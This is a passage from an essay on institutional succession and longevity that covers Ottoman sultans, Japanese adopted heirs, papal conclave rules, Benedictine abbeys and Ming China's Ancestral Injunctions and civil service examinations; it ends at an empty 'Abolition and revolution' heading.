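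Luck may not be the whole explanation, because healthier or richer kings could have had more sons and also governed better. Acharya and Lee therefore counted illegitimate sons, who could not normally inherit. If the kings' health or wealth explained the result, the number of illegitimate sons should also predict prosperity, but it does not. The test is clever, but medieval records of illegitimate children are patchy, and a badly measured variable often fails to predict anything.

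The link to modern incomes is the most doubtful step, since so much has happened in between. The political scientist Ken Opalo also asks for a tighter justification of this link in *Elite Political Stability and Development*, a generally admiring commentary. The link to medieval wars is shorter and more convincing.

*Sons and Lovers* (Wang 2018) compared more than 1,000 monarchs in China and Europe and found that the Chinese ones stayed in power longer. Wang attributes this to Chinese monarchs having many male heirs, while marriage rules in Europe kept male heirs scarce. But having many sons helps only if people agree on which one should inherit the throne.

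### The Ottoman sultans

The Ottoman sultans usually had several sons, and for about three centuries there was no fixed order of succession among them. The dynasty followed an old custom of the Eurasian steppe in which, as Kunt (2003) describes in *Sultan, Dynasty and State in the Ottoman Empire*, the throne went to the best candidate to emerge from a contest. Each prince governed a province, where he learned administration and gathered followers. When the sultan died, the princes raced to the capital to win over the army and the government, and they often went to war with each other.

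One such war lasted from 1402 to 1413 and nearly broke up the empire. The winner's grandson, Mehmed II, who conquered Constantinople in 1453, later made a law advising whichever son gained the throne to kill his brothers "in the interest of the world order". The text, quoted in History Today's *Heads Will Roll*, adds that most jurists approved. Ekinci's *The History of Fratricide in the Ottoman Empire* says the law was meant to prevent another interregnum. Sultans applied it unevenly, and some killed their brothers only long after the succession was settled.

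Semantron's *Succession and the Ottoman Sultanate* (2013), an article in a school journal, argues that generally only strong and politically able princes with the army's support could win the contest for the throne. The princes' years in the provinces also gave them practice in governing. But the final test was a civil war, and a prince could have the skills to win one but few others.

By the end of the sixteenth century, new sultans still had their brothers killed, but princes no longer fought for the throne, so the system no longer selected for ability. In 1595 Mehmed III became sultan and had nineteen brothers executed, according to EBSCO's *Mehmed III*. Many were children, and none had fought him for the throne, because he was the eldest son and the only one with a province.

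When Mehmed died in 1603, his son Ahmed I was in his early teens and had no children. If Ahmed had killed his brother Mustafa and then died, the dynasty could have ended. Ekinci recounts in *Mighty Sovereigns of Ottoman Throne* that Ahmed caught smallpox soon after his accession and spent days close to death. Börekçi's *A Dynasty at the Threshold of Extinction* cites reports in which the Venetian envoy in Istanbul described the same danger.

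Ahmed therefore confined Mustafa to the palace and let him live. EBSCO's *Reign of Sultan Ahmed I* traces the *kafes* ("cage"), the confinement of princes, to this decision. Ahmed died in 1617, when his sons were still young, and Mustafa became the first brother to succeed a sultan. From then on the throne normally went to the oldest living male of the dynasty. Ekinci credits Ahmed with introducing this rule, while Kunt attributes it to the ages and lifespans of the sultans. Kunt's account fits the events better, since the next generation was too young in both 1603 and 1617, and there is little sign of a plan.

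The new arrangement largely ended open warfare between princes but did not immediately stop the killings. Osman II had a brother put to death in 1621, and Murad IV killed three in the 1630s. The arrangement also ended the princes' training. Ahmed himself had never governed a province, and his successors could spend decades in confinement before taking the throne. Mustafa, whom many at court thought mentally ill, lost the throne within months. EBSCO's *Mustafa I* recounts that he returned after the murder of Osman II in 1622 and that his second reign also failed.

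The crown-prince problem also came back in another form. A prince in the cage could hardly organise a coup, but soldiers and courtiers could do it for him, and they had a replacement ready in the palace. They deposed Osman II in 1622, Ibrahim in 1648 and Mehmed IV in 1687. Killing brothers had prevented this, but it may also have deprived sultans of protection. *Blood Is Thicker than Water* (Kokkonen, Krishnarajan and colleagues, 2021) found that relatives on balance protected the monarch in 27 European monarchies. Male relatives mainly reduced the risk of civil war and of deposition by people outside the family. Most of these monarchies had clearer rules about which relative was next in line, so the Ottomans might not have gained as much from keeping their brothers alive.

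Even with untrained sultans, the dynasty lasted until 1922, about as long after the change as before it. Kunt notes that the grand vizier, the sultan's chief minister, had already built up his own administration during the sixteenth century. This is probably one reason the dynasty survived, since an incapable ruler does less damage when somebody else can do the work.

### Japanese firms that adopt their heirs

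Japanese business families can also deal with an unsuitable son by adopting a more suitable heir. Of the 80,790 adoptions that Japan registered in 2000, 98% were of adults. Families already adopted heirs in the Edo period (1603–1868), when a household had to pass intact to one man who bore the family name. The adopted heir took the name, swore allegiance to his new ancestors and often married a daughter of the family.

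*Adoptive expectations* (Mehrotra, Morck and colleagues, 2013) uses the carmaker Suzuki as an example. Osamu Matsuda was working at a bank when, at 28, he married a daughter of the Suzuki family and was adopted into it. He became president 20 years later, the fourth adopted heir in a row to run the company. He then chose his own son-in-law over his son to succeed him, but the son-in-law died early and Osamu had to take charge again at 77.

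Mehrotra and colleagues studied 1,367 Japanese firms that were listed on a stock exchange between 1949 and 1970, using data from 1962 to 2000. Firms under non-blood heirs (adopted sons and sons-in-law) earned an average of 5.8% a year on their assets, compared with 4.6% under blood heirs. Firms where the family kept a large shareholding but hired a professional manager earned 3.8%, and firms with no founding family in control earned 4.2%. Firms under their founders earned the most, at 7.1%. After adjustment for size, age, debt, industry and year, firms under non-blood heirs still earned 0.56 percentage points more than those under blood heirs.

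Good firms might attract good heirs, so Mehrotra and colleagues also examined 425 successions and compared profits in the two years before with the two years after. When a non-blood heir took over, the return on assets improved by 2.2 points more than when a blood heir did, and by 3.0 points more than when the family hired a manager. Only 42 of the 425 successions involved a non-blood heir, so both estimates rest on few cases.

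Talent is the obvious explanation, and non-blood heirs were twice as likely as blood heirs to have a degree from a university that admits purely on merit. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest two further effects. A son who knows his father could replace him may work harder, and ambitious managers may join a family firm because they could inherit it. These effects could explain why blood heirs in Japan also did better than hired managers, even though studies in other rich countries usually find that inherited control harms a firm.

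Blind and Lottanti von Mandach (2015), in *Not a Coincidence*, dispute much of this. They point out that the sample leaves out 117 successions that came within seven years of an earlier one, and that nobody has shown how including them would change the result. Non-blood heirs may also have followed leaders who had stayed too long, which would have given the heirs more to improve. A profitable firm can attract a better son-in-law years before he takes over, so comparing profits just before and after the handover does not fully exclude reverse causation.

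Blind and Lottanti von Mandach also question whether adoption was involved. They checked seven heirs whom Mehrotra and colleagues name as examples and found that four had never been adopted. Many adult adoptions in modern Japan are a way to reduce inheritance tax. If the other cases are similar, the advantage came mainly from arranged marriages, and it should have shrunk as more daughters chose their own husbands. They also cite Takuji Saito's study of 1990 to 1998, in which firms run by sons-in-law did worse than those run by sons.

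Non-blood heirs therefore plausibly had an advantage in the earlier decades, but its size and cause are uncertain. Some scholars also credit adoption with helping many Japanese family firms last so long, though a list of surviving firms can't show that it did.

The design is still instructive because it lets a house continue without depending on who is born into it. The name, property and family authority pass to someone whom everyone treats as a son and whose children can inherit. The family can choose him from nearly the same pool as any other employer and watch him work for years before he takes over. Non-blood heirs in the study led their firms for 18.4 years on average, almost exactly as long as blood heirs and about three times as long as hired managers in family firms.

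The weakness is that the head of the family must choose his successor and, like any ruler with that right, can delay or choose badly. A company can survive a family quarrel over succession more easily than a kingdom can survive a civil war.

Rome had some success with adoption as well. Four emperors in a row, from Trajan to Marcus Aurelius, came to power as adopted sons, and the historian Edward Gibbon considered their era the empire's longest period of good government. But none of the men who adopted them had a living son. Marcus Aurelius did have one, Commodus, and left him the empire. Commodus ruled so badly that conspirators killed him. In 22 of the 42 Japanese successions to non-blood heirs, by contrast, the family passed over a son of its own.

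## The Catholic Church: electing popes and keeping doctrine

A pope has no legitimate son to succeed him and may not name an heir, so the Church fills every vacancy by election. Leo XIV, who took office in 2025, is the 267th pope by the Church's count. Most of the rules for electing him were fixes that popes made after an earlier election had gone badly wrong.

### From unanimity to two thirds

For most of the first millennium, the clergy and people of Rome chose their bishop together. They aimed for unanimity because they took it as the sign that they had found God's choice. When they disagreed, whoever controlled the city usually decided. The political scientist Iain McLean writes on the University of Oxford's politics blog that 26 popes reigned from the mid-ninth to the mid-tenth century, and that their enemies removed twelve from office, exiled five and killed five.

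In 1058 a group of Roman nobles installed a pope of their own. Reformers drove him out, and in 1059 their candidate, Nicholas II, gave the choice of future popes to the cardinals, the senior clergy of Rome and the dioceses around it. The cardinals were not yet equals. Uckelman and Uckelman's *Strategy and Manipulation in Medieval Elections* explains that the cardinal bishops nominated a candidate, and the cardinal priests and deacons could only approve him.

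The decree settled who could vote but not how to count the votes. When the electors were divided, custom favoured the "greater and wiser part", so a losing minority could claim to be the wiser part. A minority of cardinals did this in 1130, and its candidate eventually won. Another minority tried it in 1159 with the support of Emperor Frederick I, and Alexander III, the majority's choice, needed 18 years to defeat his rivals. At the Third Lateran Council in 1179, Alexander blamed such divisions on "wicked and reckless ambition". From then on all cardinals had an equal vote, and a pope needed two thirds of the votes.

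Two candidates can't both have two thirds of the votes, and a loser would have to win over at least half of the victor's supporters to reach two thirds himself. With a simple majority, one or two defectors might be enough. Two thirds is also above the 64% threshold that rules out voting cycles, under the assumptions discussed for Venice, however many issues divide the voters. According to *An axiomatic analysis of the papal conclave* (Mackenzie, 2019), rival factions of cardinals have not simultaneously elected different popes since.

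### Locking the electors in

The new threshold made deadlock more likely, because any group with more than a third of the votes could now block an election. In 1241 the senator who governed Rome shut the cardinals in a filthy old building and threatened to dig up the dead pope and put him on display. After Clement IV died at Viterbo in 1268, the cardinals failed to agree for nearly three years. The townspeople locked them in, tore off the roof and cut their food to bread and water.

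The man they finally elected, Gregory X, turned this treatment into law in 1274. The cardinals had to live together in sealed quarters, without private rooms or contact with the outside. After three days they got only one dish at each meal, and after eight days only bread, water and wine. Such an election is called a conclave, from the Latin for "with a key".

The cardinals had opposed the law, and they soon got rid of it. The first election under it, in January 1276, took a single day. Later that year one pope suspended it and another revoked it, and the four elections that followed, from 1277 to 1294, lasted between 6 and 27 months. This comparison slightly overstates the effect of enclosure, because the kings of Sicily were meddling in those elections and the few cardinals voting were evenly divided. Enclosure makes holding out harder, but a determined faction can still do it. Even after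 the law returned for good in 1298, the cardinals took eleven months to elect a pope in 1304–05 and more than two years in 1314–16.

Popes had little reason to restore the rule, since they came from the cardinals and mostly enjoyed the same comforts. Celestine V restored it in 1294, but he was a hermit who had never been a cardinal, and he resigned a few months later. In *Electing Popes*, Colomer and McLean (1998) explain the medieval reforms as rational responses to political problems but concede that the details depended on accidents such as Celestine's unusual preferences.

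### The deadlock rule of 1996

Long conclaves became rarer, though the National Catholic Reporter counts 29 since the thirteenth century that lasted a month or more. None has gone beyond five days since 1831. Even so, in 1996 John Paul II gave the cardinals a way to break a deadlock. The original text of his rules, on the Vatican's website, provides for about 33 ballots, with pauses for prayer. If all of them failed, an absolute majority of the electors could choose either to elect a pope by absolute majority or to hold a run-off between the top two candidates, also decided by absolute majority.

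This changed the bargaining from the first ballot. A group with just over half of the votes no longer had to win anyone over. As CBS News reported, it could wait until the threshold dropped. The two-thirds rule could now delay such a group by only about two weeks, and waiting was easier because John Paul had also given the cardinals comfortable lodgings. *Temporal Omnipotence, or How Even the Pope Can Strategically Call New Elections* (Maltzman and Schwartzberg, 2013) calls his reason for the change mysterious. The obvious guess is that he feared another long vacancy like the one in the thirteenth century.

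Only the conclave of 2005 took place under this rule. The cardinals elected Joseph Ratzinger, who became Benedict XVI, after four ballots, reportedly with 84 of 115 votes, seven more than he needed for two thirds. Conclaves are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether some opponents gave in early because they expected to lose anyway. Benedict XVI (2007) repealed the rule. According to AgenSIR's *Benedict XVI*, he noted that John Paul had received many requests to bring back the old one.

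A candidate now always needs two thirds of the votes to become pope. After the same number of failed ballots, the cardinals may vote only for the two leading candidates, who may not vote. The National Catholic Reporter objects that this could make a deadlock permanent, because the cardinals can no longer turn to a third candidate as a compromise. The objection is sound, since if 131 cardinals vote in a run-off, 44 of them can block both finalists indefinitely.

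Mackenzie suggests a lottery as the last resort. Each elector would write a name on a card, and someone would draw one card and burn the others unread. Before anyone opened the remaining card, all the electors would swear to accept the man it named. A candidate's chance would equal his share of the cards, so a minority would keep some influence but lose its veto. No pope has been chosen this way, but the Bible describes the apostles drawing lots to replace Judas, and Uckelman and Uckelman note that medieval Novgorod chose nine of its bishops and archbishops by lot, usually from three nominees. Venice used lots at a much earlier stage of its procedure, to decide who would vote.

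The 2025 conclave ended well before the run-off stage. Francis died on 21 April, 133 cardinals entered the Sistine Chapel on 7 May, and the next day, on the fourth ballot, they elected Robert Prevost, the first pope from the United States. The election could have been disputed, because the written law allowed at most 120 electors and Francis had appointed cardinals beyond that limit. A week before the conclave, the cardinals declared that by doing so he had waived the limit and that all 133 could vote. Nobody of importance contested this.

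The current rules are meant to remove grounds for disputing an election. John Paul II (1996), in *Universi Dominici Gregis*, forbids the electors to change any substantial part of the procedure, even unanimously. He also excommunicates anyone who buys or sells votes, but the resulting election remains valid, so that nobody can challenge a pope by accusing him of bribery. Venetian nobles rewrote their doge's oath while the office was vacant, but only a sitting pope can change the rules for papal elections, and they apply only after he has left office.

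That doesn't stop popes from undoing one another's work. From 1621 a cardinal could not vote for himself, and a concealed signature on each ballot made it possible to check. Pius XII removed the signature in 1945 and, apparently to compensate, raised the threshold for election to two thirds plus one. John XXIII lowered it in 1962, Paul VI raised it in 1975, and John Paul II lowered it in 1996.

### Two popes from the same electors

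The two-thirds rule was meant to keep two factions from electing rival popes at the same time. It did not prevent the same cardinals from electing two popes about five months apart in 1378.

Pope Gregory XI brought the papal court back to Rome after nearly seventy years at Avignon, in what is now southern France. When he died in March 1378, sixteen cardinals, most of them French, met to replace him while a crowd outside demanded a Roman or at least an Italian. They chose the archbishop of Bari, who became Urban VI. He soon began insulting the cardinals in public and threatening to appoint enough Italian ones to outnumber them. Most of the cardinals who had elected him left Rome over the summer and declared that they had voted in fear of their lives. In September they elected one of their own, Robert of Geneva, as Clement VII.

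Historians still disagree about which man was the true pope. Under canon law, fear could invalidate a vote, and the crowd had broken into the palace. But the cardinals then crowned Urban, announced his election to Europe's rulers and asked him for favours. They did not claim to have voted out of fear until they had come to dislike him.

No court could settle the question. Under canon law, nobody could judge a pope, except perhaps for heresy, and only a pope could summon a general council of bishops. People would therefore have had to agree on who was pope before a council could meet to decide it. So kings decided for themselves, mostly according to their existing alliances. France and Scotland followed Clement at Avignon, while England and most of Germany followed Urban.

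After that, the succession rules prolonged the split. Each pope appointed cardinals, who followed the proper procedure to elect a successor when he died. Several candidates swore beforehand that they would resign if that would end the schism, but once in office they found reasons to stay. In 1409 cardinals from both sides met at Pisa, deposed both popes and elected a new one. Neither deposed pope stepped down, so three men now claimed the papacy.

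Sigismund, the German king, made the next attempt work. He pressed the Pisan pope, John XXIII, to summon a council at Constance in 1414. The members voted by nation rather than by head, so John's many Italian bishops no longer gave him an advantage. John fled in March 1415, hoping the council would break up without him. Instead it passed the decree *Haec sancta*, which declared that the council held its power directly from Christ and that everyone, even a pope, had to obey it on matters of faith, the schism and church reform. It deposed John in May. The Roman pope, Gregory XII, resigned in July, after his envoy had formally summoned the council again in his name. Benedict XIII of the Avignon line refused to resign, but he lost his Spanish supporters and the council deposed him in 1417.

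For the new election, 30 deputies from five nations joined the 23 cardinals. According to Uckelman and Uckelman, the theologian Pierre d'Ailly had proposed in 1415 that a pope should need the votes of two thirds of the cardinals and two thirds of the council's deputies. The council went further and required two thirds of each nation's deputies. Martin V, elected in November 1417, therefore had support from every group that might later have rejected him.

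Constance also ordered further councils, eventually one every ten years, which would have given the Church a regular judge over the pope. Eugene IV tried to dissolve the council that met at Basel in 1431, and in 1439 the council deposed him and elected a retired duke of Savoy as Felix V. This started a new schism, though councils were meant to end them. Most rulers stayed with Eugene or remained neutral, some in return for more control over their own churches, and Felix gave up his claim in 1449. Pius II banned appeals from a pope to a future council in 1460, and the First Vatican Council confirmed the ban in 1870.

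Popes had an interest in this outcome, since a council could depose them and take a share of their revenue and appointments. They also had a decent argument, because councils can split too, and then somebody has to decide which one is legitimate. Gregory's summons let them accept the result of Constance without accepting its theory, because on their reading the council became legitimate only when he summoned it in July 1415, three months after *Haec sancta*. As a result, the Church still has no agreed way to judge between two claimants, or to replace a pope who is mentally incapacitated.

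### Celibacy and the pope's nephews

In the early Middle Ages many priests and some bishops had wives, and their sons often took over their posts and the church's land. Reformers of the eleventh and twelfth centuries objected on religious grounds, but they also wanted to stop the church losing land and posts to these families. In 1139 the Second Lateran Council declared clerical marriages invalid, barred anyone from claiming a church office by inheritance, and restricted the ordination of priests' sons. Priests went on having children, but the children were now illegitimate and could not normally inherit.

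This protected the Church from capture by a few families, which had nearly happened to Venice's early dogeship. It also spared popes the crown-prince problem, since nobody stood to inherit the throne when they died. But a new pope still needed people he could trust, and his predecessors had appointed most of the cardinals, so he turned to his relatives, a practice called nepotism, from the Italian word for nephew.

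The results look rather dynastic. Of the 13 popes elected between 1431 and 1523, six were nephews or cousins of an earlier pope. Callixtus III made his nephew Rodrigo Borgia a cardinal. Rodrigo later became Pope Alexander VI and made his own son Cesare a cardinal. Yet none of the six directly succeeded his relative. A pope could make his nephew an elector, but he couldn't guarantee him the two-thirds majority needed to become pope.

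Celibacy kept the papacy out of private hands, but popes could still pass property to their families. In 1545 Paul III carved the duchy of Parma and Piacenza out of papal territory for his son, and the family held it until 1731. Celibacy may have made this kind of looting worse. A king who expects his son to inherit has some reason to preserve the kingdom's wealth, but a pope's family knew that its access would end when he died. Popes could enrich their relatives until 1692, when Innocent XII banned the practice and allowed popes to make at most one relative a cardinal.

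### When does a doctrine change its purpose?

The Church says its purpose is to hand on a teaching it received from Christ and the apostles. If that teaching has changed into something else, the Church has drifted by its own standard, however regular its elections are. The teaching has clearly changed in some ways, since nobody in the first century wrote about papal infallibility.

John Henry Newman, an English clergyman, took up this problem in *An Essay on the Development of Christian Doctrine* in 1845, the year he left the Church of England for Rome. Newman argued that ideas have to grow in order to stay the same in changing circumstances. A development brings out what an earlier teaching already contained, while a corruption begins to undo it. He proposed seven signs of a true development:

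- It preserves the original type.
- It keeps the same principles.
- It can absorb outside ideas without losing its identity.
- It follows logically from what came before.
- Early hints anticipate it.
- It protects earlier teaching instead of reversing it.
- It stays vigorous over a long time.

Usury is a hard case for this test. In the Middle Ages the word covered any charge for a loan, even a small one. The Third Lateran Council, which introduced the two-thirds rule, also denied Christian burial to notorious usurers. In 1311–12 the Council of Vienne declared that anyone who stubbornly denied that usury was a sin should be punished as a heretic. Today Catholics freely lend at interest, and the Vatican has its own bank.

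The change came through exceptions. Theologians let lenders claim compensation for a real loss, and later for the profit they could have made elsewhere. An investor could also share in a venture's profits if he shared the risk, as in the Venetian *colleganza*. By about 1500 merchants were combining three contracts that each seemed lawful on their own. An investor joined a partnership, gave up part of his expected profit to insure his capital, and sold the rest of his uncertain profit for a fixed 5%. The result was hard to tell from a loan at 5%. Sixtus V condemned such deals in 1586, but in the 1830s Rome told priests not to trouble people who lent at moderate legal rates, and the canon law of 1917 permitted legal interest.

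Defenders say the doctrine developed. They say the principle was always that a lender may not charge for the loan itself, which Benedict XIV repeated in 1745, but may ask for compensation if he loses something by lending. A lender in a village with nowhere to invest usually loses nothing, but in a commercial economy almost everyone who lends money gives up a possible profit, so the exception now covers nearly every loan.

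Critics argue that the Church reversed its teaching on lending and has never admitted it. Medieval popes and councils condemned lending practices that are ordinary today, and the exceptions multiplied because merchants, and the popes who borrowed from them, needed credit. In the critics' view, the principle survives only in words because it no longer forbids anything it was meant to forbid.

We cannot use Newman's signs to choose between these readings, because the result depends on how we describe the principle. The Church has kept the principle that lenders must not exploit a borrower's need but has dropped, at least in practice, the principle that they must not charge for loans. Long vigour is also poor evidence of fidelity, since an institution can drift from its principles and still thrive. Newman thought an infallible authority was needed to tell true developments from false ones. That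 completes the argument for believers, but for anyone else it means the Church certifies its own fidelity. Courts that reinterpret an old constitution are in a similar position.

### Benedictine abbeys

Monasteries are easier to study than the papacy because there are so many of them. In *The Corporate Governance of Benedictine Abbeys*, Rost, Inauen and colleagues (2008) studied all 133 Benedictine abbeys for men that ever existed in Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and German-speaking Switzerland. They ignored temporary closures and the years before 1000, when a distinct Benedictine order had not yet formed, and counted an abbey that reopened after a complete closure as a new one. This gave 150 foundations with an average life of 463 years.

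| Outcome | Foundations | Average life |
|---|---|---|
| Still open | 25 | 287 years so far |
| Closed by outside forces | 79 | 568 years |
| Closed voluntarily | 6 | 540 years |
| Mismanagement | 20 | 387 years |
| Became a collegiate church | 11 | 313 years |
| Control failure, such as a hostile takeover | 9 | 325 years |

The last three rows are the internal failures, about a quarter of the total. Rost and colleagues mostly read the conversions to collegiate churches as a sign that the leaders wanted to be rich, since members of a collegiate church could own private property, and this is a clear case of goal drift.

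The 150 foundations lasted a combined total of about 69,400 years, and 125 of them closed. That is a hazard rate of 0.18% a year, about half the rate for empires. Internal failures alone account for 0.06% a year, and an institution that faced only that risk would have a 56% chance of lasting 1,000 years.

Rost and colleagues credit the abbeys' governance. The monks elect their abbot, traditionally for life, though some abbeys now limit him to 12 years. They also vote on large purchases and new members. A candidate lives in the abbey for a few months, spends a year as a novice and takes three-year vows before the community decides whether to admit him permanently. In a visitation every four or five years, monks from other abbeys inspect the accounts, interview the community and look for abuses of authority. They can catch problems that elections can't, such as an abbot and his monks enriching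 themselves together. All of this depends on shared values, which Rost and colleagues think matter more than supervision. The monks absorb these values from daily prayer and from the rule that Saint Benedict wrote in the sixth century.

The abbeys' long lives are well documented, but the reason for them is much less certain. All the abbeys, including the 40 that failed, had roughly the same constitution, and there is no comparison group of other orders, convents or businesses. Unlike employees, monks also promise to stay for life and have no children to provide for, which could matter more than any voting rule. Rost and colleagues themselves warn that such close communities are prone to groupthink and to domination by a strong leader.

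It also means little that abbeys closed by outside forces had lived longer, because an abbey founded in 1100 could be closed in the great secularisation of 1802–03 only if it had already survived for 700 years. The researchers take the absence of internal failures since 1862 as a sign that governance improved. But only about 25 abbeys have been open at any time since then, so even at the old rate only about two failures would be expected, with a 12% chance of none. *How a multiple orientation of control reduces governance failures* (Inauen, Osterloh and colleagues, 2014) later used surveys and interviews to study visitations in 96 religious communities. This approach is more direct but relies heavily on what the communities report about themselves.

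Internal and external causes are also hard to separate. Rost and colleagues accept that an abbey's wealth or bad reputation could prompt its closure. They list a lack of adaptability as the cause of St Gall's end in 1805, after almost eleven centuries, because the abbey insisted on its old constitutional privileges when the state around it had changed.

Because each abbey governed itself, a bad abbot could damage only his own, but self-government did not protect the abbeys from a ruler who wanted every abbey's property. The Bavarian government closed dozens within about two years. Several later reopened. Metten closed in 1803 and was an abbey again by 1840, and Ettal reopened in 1907 after more than a century. The new monks could copy other houses where Benedict's rule had survived.

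## Imperial China: a founder's unchangeable laws and the civil service examinations

China's system of imperial government outlasted individual dynasties, much as Benedict's rule outlasted individual monasteries. Emperors ruled from 221 BC to 1912, and when a dynasty fell, the next one usually took over much of its administration.

In 1395 the first emperor of the Ming dynasty gave his descendants a book of laws and forbade them to change a word of it. Within seven years, one of his sons used the book to justify overthrowing the emperor's chosen heir. By contrast, the civil service examinations, which emperors often altered and sometimes suspended, lasted from 605 to 1905.

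### The Ancestral Injunctions

Zhu Yuanzhang founded the Ming dynasty in 1368. He had been a poor orphan and, for a time, a Buddhist monk before he joined a rebellion against China's Mongol rulers. Ministers, eunuchs and empresses' relatives had all seized power under earlier dynasties, and he wanted to keep the same thing from happening to his descendants.

Zhu completed the first version of his *Ancestral Injunctions* in 1373 and revised it in 1376, 1381 and 1395. With the final version, he ordered that anyone who later proposed changing his institutions be treated as a traitor. This denied his successors the chance to correct the rules, as he had done for 22 years. Some modern constitutions also contain clauses that nobody may amend, and donors often try to bind the charities they found.

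Much of the book concerns ritual, palace security and personal conduct. Its most important rule banned the office of chancellor, the minister who ran the central government for the emperor. In 1380 Zhu had executed his chancellor, Hu Weiyong, for allegedly plotting to overthrow him, then put the six ministries directly under himself and split the military command into five. If anyone proposed appointing a chancellor again, the other officials had to denounce him at once, and the proposer and his whole family would be put to death.

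According to *外廷、內府與科道*, a Chinese study of the balance of power in Ming government, Zhu wanted equally strong offices, so that none could dominate and the emperor decided everything. This worked as a defence against ministers, since no Ming official ever took the throne.

Zhu relied on his family instead. He had 26 sons, gave them princely seats around the country, and put several in command of armies on the northern frontier. Members of the imperial clan could not enter the civil service, work or trade, so the state had to support them. A prince received 10,000 piculs of grain a year (a picul was roughly 100 litres). His eldest son inherited the title, while younger sons and their descendants held progressively lower ranks. The lowest rank received 200 piculs, so even the most distant male descendant was entitled to an income.

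### How a prince used the rules to take the throne

Zhu's eldest son died in 1392, and Zhu named that son's son, Zhu Yunwen, as heir. When the founder died in 1398, Zhu Yunwen was 20 and several of his uncles had armies. The new emperor removed five of his uncles from their principalities within about a year. The strongest of the rest, Zhu Di, rebelled in 1399.

Zhu Di appealed to a clause in the Injunctions that told the princes to keep their troops ready in case wicked ministers gained control of the court. He said his nephew's advisers were such men. But the clause allowed the princes to march only on a secret order from the emperor, and Zhu Di had none. Only the emperor could have ruled on what the clause meant, and he was a party to the dispute, so the two sides settled it by war.

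The founder had executed so many of his generals that the court had to send a 65-year-old to lead its first offensive. Zhu Di took the capital, Nanjing, in 1402. His nephew vanished in a palace fire, and Zhu Di became the Yongle emperor.

After his coup, Yongle announced that he was restoring his father's institutions. He then took away most of the other princes' troops, much as his nephew had tried to do. Tsai's biography *Perpetual Happiness* describes how he also extended Chinese territory into Vietnam. The Injunctions named Vietnam among 15 countries that the founder's descendants should not invade without provocation. Yongle justified the invasion by saying that a usurper had overthrown Vietnam's ruling family.

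### Evading rules that nobody could repeal

Without a chancellor, the emperor had to do the chancellor's work. In one ten-day period late in his reign, the founder received 1,660 documents with 3,391 matters to decide, or about 340 a day. He was unusually hard-working, and few of his successors would attempt this workload.

In 1382 the Hongwu emperor appointed a few scholars of modest rank, called grand secretaries, to advise him and tutor his heir. Later emperors let them read incoming documents and attach a slip with a suggested reply, and raised their rank by also appointing them as ministers. By the sixteenth century the senior grand secretary was doing much of a chancellor's job, without anyone having had to propose restoring that forbidden office.

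The evasion kept the government running, but the men who did the work had no secure authority. Zhang Juzheng, the senior grand secretary from 1572 to 1582, carried out a national land survey and a major tax reform. In 1576 a critic accused him of behaving like a chancellor, a post the founder had abolished. Zhang kept his position because the young emperor and the chief palace eunuch supported him. After Zhang died, the emperor confiscated his family's property.

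The eunuchs gained even more from the gap. The founder had wanted them to be few and illiterate, and in 1384 he put up an iron plaque in the palace that threatened to behead any eunuch who interfered in government. But he had already sent eunuchs on official missions. In 1426 his great-grandson opened a palace school for them, and they soon began copying the emperor's decisions onto documents in red ink. An emperor who avoided his paperwork could let them make the decisions too. The eunuch Wang Zhen had the plaque removed in the 1440s. In 1449 he encouraged the emperor to lead a campaign against the Mongols, and the emperor was captured.

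The founder's successors also felt unable to revise his law code of 1397. The introduction to *『皇明條法事類纂』卷四八・刑部類・斷罪引律令 譯註稿（上）*, a Japanese translation of part of a Ming casebook, explains that when the code did not fit a case, officials reasoned by analogy from one of its articles and created a precedent. The code stayed the same, but the precedents multiplied until they caused confusion in the courts, and several emperors tried to restrict their use.

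Reinterpretation could not solve the problem of the princes' stipends. The founder had 26 sons, and by the end of the dynasty the state payroll probably included more than 100,000 members of the clan. Their number had doubled roughly every 21 years for about 250 years. The founder had also set a land tax target of about 29.5 million piculs, which later governments treated as a near-fixed ceiling. Paying all 100,000 even the minimum stipend of 200 piculs would have used up two thirds of that amount.

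The state never paid that much. In 1562 an official named Lin Run reported that the clan's stipends came to 8.5 million piculs a year, more than twice the grain sent to the capital. The government paid late, and partly in paper money that had lost nearly all its value. Many poorer members of the clan went hungry, because the law also kept them from working. Around 1600 the court began to let them take the civil service examinations.

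The Injunctions did sometimes help settle a succession. When an emperor died without a son in 1521, the senior grand secretary used a generous reading of a clause about brothers to bring a cousin to the throne peacefully. Later in the century, officials cited the book against the Wanli emperor, who wanted to pass over his eldest son but gave in after about fifteen years. In both cases the founder's authority gave people something to agree on, which is an advantage of a text that nobody can change.

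Nobody could openly discuss the faults of the Ming founder's Injunctions. A legal chancellor with limited powers might well have been safer than a eunuch with unlimited access to the emperor, but proposing to appoint a chancellor was a capital crime. The Ming lasted 276 years, longer than most empires. The Injunctions may have contributed by keeping ministers weak, but they also left the state with weak leadership and growing expenses.

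### How the examinations worked

The examinations gave emperors another way to control powerful people, by making ambitious families compete for honours that only the state could grant. The economists Bai and Jia studied what happened when the system ended in *Elite Recruitment and Political Stability* (2016). Their 2015 draft also describes how it worked under the Qing, the dynasty after the Ming.

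| Level | Frequency | Degree | Average age of holders | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefecture | Twice every three years | *Xiucai* | 24 | Tax exemption, protection from corporal punishment |
| Province | Every three years | *Juren* | 30 | Eligibility for lower offices |
| Capital, then palace | Every three years | *Jinshi* | 35 | Often a high government post |

Candidates first had to pass a test in their home county. Almost any man could enter, at any age and as often as he liked. At least two million registered for each round of the prefectural examination, and about 30,000 (1.5%) passed. If the odds were the same every time, a candidate who tried ten times would have a 14% chance of earning a degree.

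Clerks copied the essays before marking so that examiners could not recognise a candidate's handwriting. The sons of central government officials had to compete in their home prefectures, away from their fathers' colleagues. Cheating continued, and in 1781 the emperor executed 56 officials in one province for selling degrees.

Anonymous marking did nothing about regional inequality. In 1397 every successful candidate in the highest examination came from the south, which was richer and had better schools. The Ming founder had new examiners add 61 names to the list and punished the original examiners. His successors soon introduced regional quotas, which excluded some better-scoring southerners but gave every region men in government and families with a reason to support it.

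The Qing also fixed the number of men who could pass the first level in each county and prefecture. Common county quotas were 8, 12, 15 and 20. They stayed the same from 1724 until 1851, when a civil war began and the court offered extra places to areas that helped fight the rebels.

Most degree holders never got a government post. They taught, settled disputes and managed local affairs. They and their immediate families made up about 2% of the population, and their sons could not inherit the degree. Hao, Liu, Weng and colleagues (2022), in *The Making of Bad Gentry*, argue that the hope of promotion also restrained these local elites. They collected extra taxes to pay for local public goods, and the state could disqualify them from higher degrees if they were corrupt. After the state abolished the examinations, protests against local elites increased more in prefectures where promotion prospects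 had been better.

### Abolition and revolution

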